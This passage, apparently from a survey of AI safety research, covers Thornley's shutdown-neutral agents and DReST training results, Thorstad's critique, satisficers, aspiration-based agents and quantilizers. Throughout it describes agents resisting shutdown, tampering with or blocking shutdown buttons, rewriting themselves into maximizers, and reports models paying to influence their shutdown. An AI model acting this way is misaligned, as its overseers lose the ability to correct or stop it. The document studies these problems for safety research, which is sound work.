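| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options one length at a time, and it allows shutdown because doing so gives it one more paperclip at either length.

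### When tampering is free

Neutrality leaves many other choices undecided. Suppose an agent can earn $1 now, or invest and earn $3 at the next step if it is still running. Taking the dollar is better if the agent runs for one step, and investing is better if it runs for two, so neither option is better at both lengths.

Thornley fills this gap with a stronger rule, Neutrality+. The agent adds up the utility it expects at each length, ignoring how its choice affects the probability of each length. If a dollar counts equally at both lengths, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. Designers can give one length more weight than another. Under this rule, the agent behaves like a utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it shuts down. Thornley sees this as an advantage over the agents of Armstrong and Holtman, which plan as though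 they will never shut down and so have no reason to stay ready for shutdown.

Neutrality+ gives the agent complete preferences over the choices Thornley expects it to face in deployment, which brings back the fragility of indifference. In the paperclip example, if resisting shutdown uses no resources, both actions yield the same totals at each length, and neither version of Neutrality favours either one. Under Thornley's rule for such cases, the agent chooses at random among the options it doesn't rank below any other, so it would resist some of the time. If resisting gained it a thousandth of a paperclip at each length, it would resist every time.

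When the agent chooses between fixed lengths, as it does in training, it still has no preference between them after one option is made slightly better. In deployment, as under utility indifference, the safety of the button depends on tampering being a net loss for the agent. Thornley thinks this will almost always be true, because resistance takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could have used for its goal. People could discourage resistance further, for example by training the agent to be weakly averse to it or by pledging not to trade with agents that resist. Carey's doubt that designers can count on tampering being a net loss applies here as well.

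Thornley discusses several exceptions. An agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button simply because that is the most convenient site. Thornley proposes providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident. An agent might also create other agents that aren't neutral. Thornley expects it to copy itself instead, which is easier and would preserve its neutrality.

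The case is harder when an agent treats successful resistance as evidence of its own power. Suppose it expects a total of 10 paperclips if it resists and runs for two steps, and still 0 if it runs for one. With equal weights, resisting scores 10 and allowing shutdown scores 4, so Neutrality+ favours resisting. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt at resistance would be even stronger evidence of power. If the agent expects 11 paperclips in that case, it will choose the feeble attempt, which in the example raises its chance of running for two steps only from 10% to 10.01%. This reply relies on the agent drawing that inference.

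Neutral agents can also "manage the news", as Soares and colleagues' agent did. In one example, a coin toss determines whether later work will be worth $0 or $3. The agent can build a robot that will prevent shutdown only if the work will be worth $3. This raises its expected total in the longer run from 2.5 to about 3.3 and leaves its total in the shorter run at 2. Thornley expects that in most cases such commitments would reduce the agent's payoff enough to deter it. If the agent couldn't bind itself in advance, with a robot or otherwise, it would accept shutdown after seeing the coin, provided that resisting would reduce its payoff.

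### Training agents to choose at random

An ordinary reward teaches an agent to choose whichever length earns more. To prevent this, Thornley and several collaborators designed a reward called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent repeats the same task many times without seeing or remembering which lengths it chose before. On attempt number i,

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

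Here c is the agent's score, m is the highest score possible at the length it chose, k is the number of available lengths, and a is how many times it has already chosen that length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. Dividing by m removes the advantage of a longer run, because a perfect score at any length counts as 1.

The other factor penalizes repetition. Suppose λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths. If the agent has chosen the short length ten times in a row, a perfect short run on the eleventh attempt earns 0.9^5, or about 0.59, while a perfect long run earns 0.9^(−5), or about 1.69. An agent that could remember its choices would alternate between the lengths, but without memory the best it can do is choose each length half the time. The designers prove that any policy with the highest expected reward over two or more attempts chooses evenly among the lengths and gets the best possible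 score at each.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tested the reward on simple agents that collect coins in a small grid. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown. The agents learned to vary their lifespans and to collect coins effectively, but the researchers trained them on only one grid at a time.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, moved to neural networks, training them on 976 grids and testing them on 200 unfamiliar ones. They measured randomness by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, an agent that always picks the same one scores 0, a three-to-one split scores 0.81, and an even split scores 1. Agents with an ordinary reward scored 0 on the test grids, while the DReST agents scored about 0.75 to 0.77.

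The DReST agents also collected 74% of the coins available at their chosen lengths, compared with 64% to 67% for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so the researchers suspect that random choice helped keep the DReST agents from overfitting to those grids.

In April 2026 the group also reported a score of 0.96 for a language model. In October it announced that some of its language-model results were partly due to the order of the options. A model that always takes the first option will seem to choose at random between lengths if researchers shuffle the list.

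For the revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the researchers randomized the order of the options and fine-tuned four larger models on 2,048 prompts. Each prompt described a task and asked the model to choose when it would shut down and, in most cases, how good its work would be. The models' choices remained random even when the researchers held the order fixed.

The researchers then tested whether the models would accept lower scores to influence when they shut down, which the training prompts hadn't covered. In one prompt, the model has a 65% chance of shutting down early and producing work that scores 3, and a 35% chance of shutting down late and producing work that scores 9. By spending time on a script, it can change the chances to 25% and 75%, but its work will then score 1 if it shuts down early and 7 if it shuts down late. The script raises the expected score from 5.1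 to 5.5, yet a neutral agent would decline because the score falls by 2 whether shutdown is early or late. In a second test, the gains in expected score were always small.

| Model | Entropy, ordinary reward | Entropy, DReST | Pays to influence shutdown, ordinary reward | Pays, DReST | Pays when the gain is small, ordinary reward | Pays when the gain is small, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
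| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 | 0.80 | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 | 0.76 | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 | 0.65 | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 | 0.88 | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

Each entropy score comes from only eight answers per prompt, so even a perfectly random model would score about 0.90. By that measure, the training worked well. The training had much less effect on the models' willingness to pay. All four still paid to influence shutdown in about two-thirds or more of their answers on the main test. By Thornley's argument, a competent agent with no preference between lengths would never pay, so either these models still have some preference or they don't follow the principle about costs.

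Added randomness alone doesn't explain the improvement, because it would push the rates towards 50%, and two of the models fell below that on the second test. The researchers also tested cases where influencing shutdown improves the model's work at one or both lengths without harming it at either. In those cases, the DReST models influenced shutdown 95% to 100% of the time. Neutrality permits this, and with a real shutdown button it would be dangerous, because the model would benefit from tampering.

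### Would a tie-breaker turn the agent back into a maximizer?

Critics object that an agent with preferential gaps is very close to an ordinary utility maximizer, because it lacks only a rule that always picks the same option wherever it has no preference. If its designers don't supply that rule, the agent might add it itself, because complete preferences could get it more of what it already wants.

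This could happen to the fact-finding agent. Suppose it will face one of two choices with equal probability. One is between a short run with five facts and a long run with two. The other is between a short run with two facts and a long run with five. If the agent decides by coin toss, it will average 3.5 facts at either length. If it commits in advance to taking the run with more facts, it will get five facts at either length, and its chance of a long run will still be one half. A neutral agent would therefore strictly prefer to commit. But if it kept this rule for all later choices, it would prefer a long run with five facts to a short run with four and might resist shutdown to get it.

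Not every tie-breaker has this effect. An agent that always took the longer run would choose a long run with no facts over a short run with five, making it more averse to shutdown than an ordinary fact maximizer. If the agent followed an arbitrary list instead, its choices could form a cycle. The list might rank a short run with four facts above a long run with three, and that long run above a short run with five, while the agent still preferred five facts to four in a short run. No utility function fits those choices. The even random draw that DReST rewards avoids both results.

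Another version of the objection is that agents with gaps in their preferences will lose out in a series of trades. An agent starts with a short run and five facts, and swaps them for a long run and four facts because it has no preference between the two. It then swaps those for a short run and four facts. Each trade seems acceptable, but the agent ends up with one fewer fact than it started with. It might fill the gaps in its preferences to avoid such losses.

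Thornley, citing work by Sami Petersen, replies that the agent can take its past choices into account. For example, it could refuse any option that it considers worse than one it has already given up. If it had given up the short run with five facts, it would refuse the short run with four and keep the long run. Without that history, it could choose either. Because its choice between the same two options depends on what came before, no fixed ranking of the two would reproduce its behaviour.

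This rule prevents the loss from trading, but it doesn't remove the incentive to make a commitment before the choices arise. Thornley acknowledges that neutral agents might have reasons to change their own preferences, but argues that such changes are likely to be difficult and take a lot of resources. A neutral agent also wouldn't give anything up to hide the changes in order to avoid shutdown, so people would have a good chance of noticing. These expectations are reasonable for an agent that would have to retrain itself, but less so for one that could write itself a note saying "always take the run with more facts".

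Neutrality+ already makes the agent an unusual kind of utility maximizer once it is deployed, so the critics are right that it ends up with complete preferences. Thornley's proposal requires only that those preferences not depend on the agent's influence over when it shuts down.

### Is the problem serious enough to justify the cost?

Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* questions whether this design is needed and whether it is worth its drawbacks. Thorstad argues that Thornley's first theorem leaves out the request to shut down. When people urgently ask an agent to stop, they give it evidence that continuing could be disastrous. An agent that cares about what people want would also dislike defying them. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

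The theorem leads to a catastrophe only if we also assume that the agent badly misunderstands what people want or largely doesn't care. Thornley argues that it will be hard to build agents that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that an agent could often fail to do what people want and still stop when they warned it of a catastrophe.

Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence thin. In one study of thirteen models, the three most capable kept working through a shutdown warning in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% or less in two of them, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply with the shutdown request.

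These points weaken the claim that shutdown resistance is likely by default. They matter less if POST is a safeguard for cases where other training has failed, which is how *Towards Shutdownable Agents* presents it. An agent that cares about human wishes may not need the safeguard. The disagreement is then over how likely developers are to build an agent that doesn't care, and neither Thornley's theorems nor Thorstad's objections give a probability.

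Thorstad's second criticism is that neutral agents perform worse. They reason like someone who refuses to pay taxes because they would rather keep the money whether or not they go to jail, ignoring that paying makes jail less likely. In a grid where pressing a button gives the agent time to reach more coins, an ordinary agent presses it, while a DReST agent does so only half the time. Thorstad notes that adding coins to the longer route can make the number of coins lost arbitrarily large. But an agent that chooses evenly between two lengths and does its best at each still averages at least half of the maximum.

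Thornley considers a similar case, in which a shady character offers to protect your parked car for $10. You should pay, because you would rather lose $10 than find a smashed windscreen. A neutral agent does not prefer a longer run, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. This defends the agent's rationality, but Thorstad objects to what the agent's users lose.

One of Thornley's own examples shows how much a user could lose by relying on a neutral agent. The agent can earn its user $1 by honest work or $2 by theft. If it is still running at the next step, it will earn another $100. The chance of an early shutdown is 99% after theft and 1% after honest work. The neutral agent steals, because theft earns $1 more whether or not it is shut down early. The user's expected earnings are then $3, compared with $100 from honest work.

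Thornley replies that people could shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing. That would correct this choice, though the agent would still ignore the risk of an early shutdown in other choices. Thornley accepts this recklessness so that people can try again. How serious the drawback would be in realistic work is still unknown, because the experiments measured performance only relative to the length of each run. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* leaves the broader measurement to future work.

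## What does a satisficer do once its target is met?

Utility-indifferent and neutral agents both still look for the option that scores highest by some standard. Mild optimization covers designs that pursue a goal without searching for the most extreme way to reach it. The oldest of these is the satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold. A courier agent that needs only a 90% chance of delivering on time doesn't have to close the road, because the usual route is good enough. But closing the road also meets the threshold, so the goal doesn't rule it out.

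### The first acceptable option

The idea of satisficing comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that people don't perform the calculations that economic theory assumes. They may sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory instead of ranking them all. Someone selling a house might decide to accept any offer of at least $15,000. A rational seller would presumably prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each one before seeing the next.

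Sorting options this way saves a lot of work. Simon tried it on two chess positions, where the next sixteen moves could be played in about 10^24 legal ways. Looking for a good move instead of the best one left fewer than 100 continuations to examine.

Simon assumes that people who examine options in sequence take the first satisfactory one. This is enough to predict which offer a house seller will accept, because the buyers determine the order of the offers. A chess player with several ways to force checkmate is much harder to predict, because Simon had no theory of the order in which the player would consider them.

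The courier agent has the same problem. With a threshold of 0.90, every plan except staying put is acceptable, so the agent's choice among them depends on how it searches.

| How the agent selects a plan | Maximizer closes the road | Satisficer closes the road |
|---|---|---|
| First in the original table | 0% | 0% |
| First in alphabetical order | 100% | 100% |
| Uniform draw | 50% | 25% |
| Draw weighted by base probability | 9.1% | 1.0% |

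With either kind of draw, the satisficer closes the road less often than the maximizer, because the usual road and the side streets also qualify. But a uniform draw still depends on how the programmer lists the plans. If the closure were listed as nine separate plans, the satisficer would close the road 75% of the time.

The threshold also affects how many options a satisficer has to choose among. Simon suggested that people raise their standards when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower their standards when such options are hard to find, which would tend to leave only a few acceptable options. A courier agent that raised its threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 would have the same choice as a maximizer, between the backup and the closure.

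A satisficer has no rule for choosing among options that meet its target unless a designer adds one. Animals seem to have such a rule. According to *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), foraging animals tend to prefer variable food sources when they expect to fall short of what they need, and reliable ones when they expect to have enough.

### A threshold or a cap?

There are two common ways to make "enough" precise, and they lead to different behaviour. A satisficer, in the sense used here, accepts an option if its expected utility is at least t. A maximizer with a capped utility function instead treats every outcome better than t as worth exactly t. Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) distinguishes the two, and a commenter on it describes a gamble on which they behave differently when the target is nine paperclips.

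| Option | Expected number of paperclips | Expected number with a cap of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine for certain | 9 | 9 |
| A 90% chance of ten | 9 | 8.1 |
| A 1 in 10^100 chance of 10^101 | 10 | Almost 0 |

The satisficer accepts all three options, including a gamble that will almost certainly produce nothing, while the capped maximizer takes only the first. But the capped maximizer might obsessively recount the paperclips it has already made, because each recount makes it slightly more certain that it has nine and so slightly raises its expected utility. The satisficer can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten.

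A capped goal also saturates, so all plans certain to produce at least nine paperclips tie. A cap wouldn't help the courier agent either. A delivery either arrives on time or doesn't, so capping the value of success at 0.9 multiplies every plan's score by 0.9, and the backup and the closure would still tie for first place at 0.891.

The discussion of Armstrong's post also considers the alternative of requiring the satisficer to keep its expected utility above the threshold after reaching it. Such an agent could then blind itself or turn itself off, because new information might lower its estimate.

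### A minute before pressing the button

In 2015 Armstrong argued that the main problem with satisficers is that their behaviour is undefined. In his example, an agent's utility grows with the square of the number of paperclips it makes, though for astronomically large numbers the function becomes much stranger and eventually rewards human frowns. The agent's threshold is 0.5, and in one minute it will be able to meet it by pressing a button that makes a single paperclip, which is worth 1.

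Several different plans would meet the agent's threshold. It could spend that minute rewriting itself as a dedicated button-presser. It could write an enormous work of Harry Potter fan fiction and force people on Reddit to think of creative ways to press the button. It could send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese, and then press the button. Or it could turn itself into a maximizer of almost any function v, since in general either v or its opposite would still lead it to press the button.

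The definition of a satisficer doesn't specify what counts as the "minimum" required, though people tend to imagine that a satisficer does only that. Armstrong concluded that designers who want low impact, or any other particular behaviour, have to build it in deliberately.

One commenter on the 2011 post observed that people usually want satisfaction quickly. But an agent given that preference becomes a maximizer of speed, so the courier agent would close the road whenever that was the fastest plan.

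### Do satisficers want to become maximizers?

The 2011 post makes a stronger claim, that a satisficer able to improve itself has an easy way to reach its target, which is to become a maximizer. If U is the agent's utility, then

E[U, if the agent maximizes U] ≥ E[U, if the agent satisfices U].

This holds because a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes another. An exception is when others punish agents for being maximizers. So a satisficer with a complicated strategy for reaching its target could also become a maximizer and let the maximizer carry out the strategy. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are likely to be as dangerous as maximizers, unless their designers ban every variant of this trick.

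The inequality shows that a satisficer would accept becoming a maximizer, but not that it would prefer to. Commenters objected that an agent whose expected utility already exceeded the threshold would be satisfied to stay as it was. When both options exceed the threshold, the agent is indifferent between them and needs a tie-breaker. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would by itself meet the target, whereas remaining a satisficer might not.

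Armstrong also relied on self-modification being the simpler route. But simplicity doesn't affect whether a plan meets a satisficer's threshold, and it wasn't part of the utility function in Armstrong's explosives example. The argument therefore applies best to a satisficer that examines simple plans first and takes the first acceptable one. Suppose the courier agent instead picks uniformly at random from five acceptable plans, one of which is "become a maximizer". It closes the road directly 20% of the time. Another 20% of the time it becomes a maximizer, which closes the road in half of those cases, so the road is closed 30% of the time overall.

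A satisficer sometimes has to rewrite itself to meet its target. The commenter BruceyB imagines Sally the Satisficer, who wants an expected nine paperclips and appears on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can refuse to get ten. As a satisficer, Sally would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. A maximizer would hold out for ten and expect 9, so Sally can reach her target only by becoming one.

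Sally needs to rewrite herself only if her target is above 8.5 and no higher than 9. If she wanted only 8.5, both choices would be acceptable and her tie-breaking rule would decide. If she wanted 9.5, she would refuse the nine without rewriting herself, but her expectation before the toss would still be only 9.

Sally could also avoid rewriting herself by choosing a complete strategy before the toss and sticking to it. Armstrong took this to mean that such an agent would behave like a maximizer. Another commenter pointed out that the agent would still differ from a maximizer, because it would use its original tie-breaking rule to choose whenever several strategies exceeded the threshold.

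The title of Armstrong's post is an overstatement, since most satisficers would merely be willing to become maximizers, though that willingness is still a reason for concern. A satisficer might also build a maximizing machine to do its work, and the machine could keep going after the target was met. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about how many utility functions favour staying operational also applies to satisficers whose choices depend only on expected utility.

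### Armstrong's attempted repairs

In *Defining a limited satisficer*, Armstrong lists properties that a low-impact satisficer should have. It should give little help to an agent that maximizes the same utility function and put up little resistance to an agent that minimizes it. Its existence should also make almost no difference to how well agents with many other possible goals could do.

An ordinary satisficer can easily fail the second of these tests. As one commenter points out, if a minimizer threatened to push the satisficer below its threshold, the satisficer would use everything it had to stop the minimizer. Armstrong therefore wanted the threshold to depend on how hard the goal was to achieve.

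Another commenter proposed adding a proposal sequence, the order in which a satisficer considers solutions, to its utility function and threshold. Together, the three determine exactly which solution it picks. A well-behaved satisficer would start with the solutions that take the least effort and do the least harm to others. If its task were to keep a room at the right brightness, it would try adjusting the curtains long before launching a satellite to block the sun, and it would almost certainly never consider destroying the sun.

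This would work well for the courier agent, which would consider the usual road before the closure and stop searching there. But the designer needs a measure of harm to others, which the courier's utility function lacks. Ordering solutions strictly by harm also means solving a second optimization problem, so the commenter suggested an order that only generally puts less harmful solutions first.

Armstrong's own design, in *Creating a satisficer* (2015), is meant to work without a list of harms. It uses two hypothetical maximizers, a designer and a verifier. The designer aims to increase u, the satisficer's goal, and to decrease another quantity, v. The verifier aims to increase v and puts a very small weight, ε, on increasing u. The designer creates the satisficer, but the verifier can veto it.

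Suppose the satisficer would raise u by 1. The designer doesn't want it to raise v too, and the verifier would veto it if it lowered v by more than ε, so v should stay about where it was. Armstrong hoped that the designer, not knowing what v is, would have to create a satisficer with little effect on anything. For instance, if v might be the speed of traffic, a courier that closed roads would risk a veto.

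Jessica Taylor, who later designed causal indifference, objected that this protects only what the possible versions of v measure. If none of them came close to human values, the satisficer could destroy what people care about without affecting any of those measures. Armstrong answered that destroying human values on a large scale would mean killing or neutralizing people. He argued that this would have a large effect on v, because almost any v would be easier to maximize with nobody left to resist.

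Taylor replied that an agent could cancel out such effects by randomizing. If some v has an expected value of 50, the agent could toss a coin and give control of the world to a system that raises v to 100 on heads, or to one that lowers it to 0 on tails. The expected value is still 50, but the world is certain to end up at one of the extremes. Taylor's version adjusts the probabilities so that this works for almost every v at once. Armstrong's scheme is based on a satisficer's effect on expected values, so it has no obvious defence against this.

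### Aiming for a target instead of a minimum

SatisfIA, a research project led by the mathematician Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, changes the agent's goal from getting at least a certain amount to making the expected amount equal a target, which the project calls an aspiration. A satisficer sent to harvest ten apples could meet its goal by harvesting every apple in the orchard, but an aspiration-based agent would aim for an average of ten.

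An exact target doesn't rule out gambles like Taylor's. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, one of the project's posts, gives the example of an agent that has to return the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. The agent could meet the target on average by causing either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect, each with the right probability.

The project's basic algorithm is meant to avoid such extremes. For every action, the agent first calculates a feasible range, from the lowest to the highest expected total it could still get after taking that action. It then repeats these steps until the task ends:

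1. Give each action its own target, as close to the current target as the action's feasible range allows.
2. Pick one action whose target is no higher than the current one, and one whose target is no lower.
3. Calculate the probabilities that make the average of these two targets equal the current target.
4. Draw one of the two actions with those probabilities and carry it out.
5. Set a new target at the same relative position in the new situation's feasible range as the action's target had in its own range.

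In the project's example, a household robot has a target of 2.5 apples on average. The market sells apples in packs of three, and the robot can buy one or two packs. If it takes public transport, it has only a two-thirds chance of arriving before the market closes.

| Action | Feasible range | Target for the action |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the market | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Take public transport | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
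| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

If the robot picks walking and staying at home as its two actions, it walks with probability 5/6 and buys one pack, for an average of 2.5. If it picks public transport and staying at home, it always takes public transport, because that action's target is already 2.5. That target is a quarter of the way up the range for public transport, which runs from 2 to 4, so if the robot reaches the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. It reaches the market with probability 2/3, so the average is again 2.5.

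The algorithm provably works whenever the target is feasible and the agent's model of the world is correct. Step 3 keeps the average on target across the agent's own random choices, and step 5 keeps it on target across events the agent can't control.

The algorithm can still lead to extreme behaviour when a target lies outside an action's range. If the robot wanted five apples but took public transport, its target would drop to four, the top of that action's range. It would then act as a maximizer and buy as many apples as it could at the market. The project suggests calculating the ranges from policies more moderate than maximizing and minimizing.

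Step 2 doesn't specify which two actions to pick, so the agent still needs a tie-breaking rule. With an exact target of 0.90, the courier agent can take the usual road or the side streets. It can also close the road with probability 10/11 and otherwise stay put, since 10/11 of 0.99 is 0.90. In this case, the exact target reduces the chance of closing the road from 25% for a satisficer that draws uniformly to about 7.6% for an agent that picks both of its candidate actions uniformly.

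### Choosing among the ways to hit the target

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), Dima, Fischer and colleagues treat this remaining freedom as the main attraction of the approach. Their algorithm handles several quantities at once and lets the user specify an acceptable range instead of a single number. For example, the user could ask for ten pieces of fruit at no more than one euro each. The agent picks one candidate from all its actions, using any criteria the designer likes, and gives it as high a probability as the target allows. It assigns the remaining probability to other actions that keep the average within the range.

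If the acceptable range includes the highest possible value, the agent starts out as a satisficer. But the algorithm can shrink the range during the task, and the range may then exclude that value. Such a satisficer can therefore become less inclined to maximize over time, the opposite of what Armstrong predicted.

One of the proposed safety criteria is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried to, or if it malfunctioned. The measure is Shannon entropy, and Dima and colleagues calculate it backwards from the end of the task:

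H(s) = log Σ exp(H(s, a)),

where the sum runs over the actions a available in situation s. If an agent has one step left and two actions with different, certain outcomes, its disordering potential is log 2, or about 0.7. With 200 such actions, it is about 5.3. An agent that prefers low values will tend to avoid situations in which it could cause a lot of disorder.

Another criterion is to stay close to a default policy, such as one learned by watching people do similar tasks. This would count against closing the road, since human couriers rarely do it. A designer can also ask for low variance, which would count against gambles like the one between an ice age and a greenhouse effect.

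In one of the project's examples, an agent has a week to collect fourteen apples and can harvest at most six a day. One penalty on extreme targets led it to harvest six apples on each of the first two days and two on the third. A similar penalty on extreme daily harvests led it to do nothing for four days and then harvest two, six and six. Neither penalty prevented extreme harvests, because each was calculated only one step ahead.

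Dima and colleagues advise against always taking the action with the best safety score, because any criterion can become another objective for the agent to over-optimize. They suggest choosing at random, with each action's probability proportional to exp(−β × score), where higher scores are worse and β controls how much the scores matter. Suppose three of the courier agent's four acceptable plans score 0 and the fourth, closing the road, scores 1. With β = 3, the agent would close the road about 1.6% of the time. A larger β would make closures rarer, but would also make the agent rely more on the score being right.

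They also regard random choice among adequate actions as a safety measure in itself, because a random action is very unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way. This is plausible when harmful actions are rare, but it is less reassuring for the courier agent, because one in four of its acceptable plans blocks the road.

### Results so far

The project first tried to train aspiration-based agents by trial and error. In *Aspiration-based Q-learning* (2023), the agents did fairly well at choosing repeatedly among slot machines with different payouts, but often missed their targets in more complex settings, such as small grid worlds.

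The main difficulty was that aspiration-based agents need accurate estimates of value, whereas a maximizer only needs estimates that rank the best action first. Suppose two actions are really worth 20 and 10, but an agent early in training estimates them at 2 and 1. A maximizer still chooses correctly. For an agent aiming for 10, both estimates fall short, so it takes the higher one and gets 20 instead of 10. Low estimates can therefore make an aspiration-based agent behave like a maximizer, and the experiments showed this pattern early in training.

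Heitzig then switched to agents that plan with a model of the world they already have, as in the two algorithms above. The guarantees hold mathematically in that setting. Dima and colleagues' numerical experiments tested how quickly the algorithm finds the policies its calculations need, and the learning experiments tested whether agents hit their targets. Neither set tested whether the safety criteria make an agent safer.

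*Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* acknowledged in 2024 that the project had reached no clear conclusions, and left open whether an agent might get other agents to maximize something for it. An aspiration-based agent has less reason to do this than a satisficer, since a maximizer would usually overshoot the target. But it could combine a maximizer with some action that falls short, as in Taylor's coin toss.

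In newer work with Ram Potham, Heitzig returns to an explicit objective. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that AI agents should increase people's power, meaning their ability to pursue diverse goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops an objective function that combines many people's long-term power and gives weight to avoiding inequality and risk. An agent with such an objective would probably have a reason to leave the road open even if no safety criterion covered traffic, because a closed road limits what the other drivers can do.

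## How much of a quantilizer's behaviour comes from its base distribution?

Unlike a satisficer, a quantilizer has a built-in rule for choosing among acceptable plans. Its designers give it a base distribution, a set of probabilities over plans that they consider reasonably safe, and it draws a plan at random from the best fraction q of that distribution.

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. MIRI's summary, *New paper*, gives the example of an AI that maximizes its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer whose base distribution reflects what human traders do will seldom choose a plan that crashes the market, because human traders seldom choose such plans.

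### Drawing from the best fraction

A quantilizer chooses in four steps:

1. Rank the options from highest to lowest expected utility.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up base probabilities until the total reaches q. If the last option would take the total past q, count only the part of its probability that fits.
3. Divide each counted probability by q, so that they add up to 1.
4. Draw one option with these probabilities.

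If q is 1, the agent copies the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer that ignores any option with base probability zero.

Let γ(a) be the base probability of option a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. In step 2 the agent never counts more than γ(a) for any option, so after step 3

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q.

No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Now suppose that each option has a hidden cost c(a), which the utility function leaves out and which is never negative. Then

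E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a) / q) · c(a) = E_γ[c] / q.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most ten times as much harm on average as drawing from the base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 at most a hundred times as much. The proof works for any measure of harm that is never negative, so the designers don't need to list the possible harms.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on cost has a higher expected utility. In effect, the limit gives each option a quota of γ(a)/q, and an agent gets the most utility by filling the quotas in order, starting with the highest-utility option. Exceeding a quota is risky. Suppose closing the road costs other people 100 and the other courier plans cost them nothing. Human couriers close the road 1% of the time, so their average cost is 1, but an agent that always closes the road has an average cost of 100. If no human courier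 ever uses a plan, its hidden cost could be any size without affecting the human average.

The same limit applies to building a maximizer, which a satisficer might do to reach its target. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if such a plan is very unlikely under its base distribution. If human couriers would build a maximizer once in a million deliveries, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so at most once in 100,000.

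### Ties at the cut-off

Step 1 is incomplete if some options have equal utility. Suppose the courier agent has q = 0.5. The backup courier and the closure come first, with a combined base probability of 0.11, so the agent needs another 0.39. The next two plans, the usual road and the side streets, tie at a utility of 0.90 and have a combined base probability of 0.85. Their order determines which of them supplies the remaining 0.39.

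Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, follows Taylor in allowing any order among tied options. Turner and Tadepalli give a formula that doesn't need an order. They find the cut-off M, which is the lowest utility such that all the options strictly above it have a combined base probability of at most q. If P_above is the combined probability of the options above M, and P_at that of the options exactly at M, then

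Q(a) = γ(a) / q, if a is above M

Q(a) = (γ(a) / q) × (q − P_above) / P_at, if a is exactly at M

Q(a) = 0, if a is below M.

Options at the cut-off thus share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities. The usual road's probability is (0.60 / 0.5) × (0.39 / 0.85), or about 55%.

| Plan | Base distribution | Proportional sharing | Side streets ranked first | Usual road ranked first |
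|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the usual road | 60% | 55% | 28% | 78% |
| Take side streets | 25% | 23% | 50% | 0% |
| Hire a backup courier | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Close the road | 1% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Stay put | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three versions have the same expected utility, and none makes any plan more than twice as likely as it was in the base distribution. But the agent might send half its deliveries through the side streets or none, depending on the order of the tied plans, which the programmer may never have thought about.

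A programmer can also lose the guarantee here. Carey's formula identifies the cut-off option by its utility, which is ambiguous because both roads have a utility of 0.90. If the program ranks the side streets above the usual road but treats the side streets as the cut-off option, the formula gives them a probability of 78%, above the limit of 50%. Carey's proof of the limit assumes that the cut-off option and everything above it have a combined base probability of at least q, which rules this case out. A program needs to check that this assumption holds.

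### When the utility function decides nothing

With a constant utility function, all five plans are at the cut-off, so P_above is 0 and P_at is 1. The formula then reduces to Q(a) = γ(a) for any q. Even with q = 0.01, an agent that shares probability proportionally chooses each plan as often as a human courier would, so it closes the road 1% of the time.

If the agent instead ranks the closure first, as it does under the alphabetical rule, the closure's base probability of 0.01 fills the entire top 1%, and the agent closes the road every time. It is then 100 times as likely to close the road as a human courier, the most the 1/q limit allows. If each closure does 100 units of harm, the agent does 100 units on average, compared with 1 under proportional sharing. The 1/q limit holds under any tie-breaking rule, but the choice of rule can completely change the agent's behaviour.

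The original utility function leads to a similar result when q is small.

| q | Most the guarantee allows for closing the road | Proportional sharing | Closure ranked first | Backup ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.11 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
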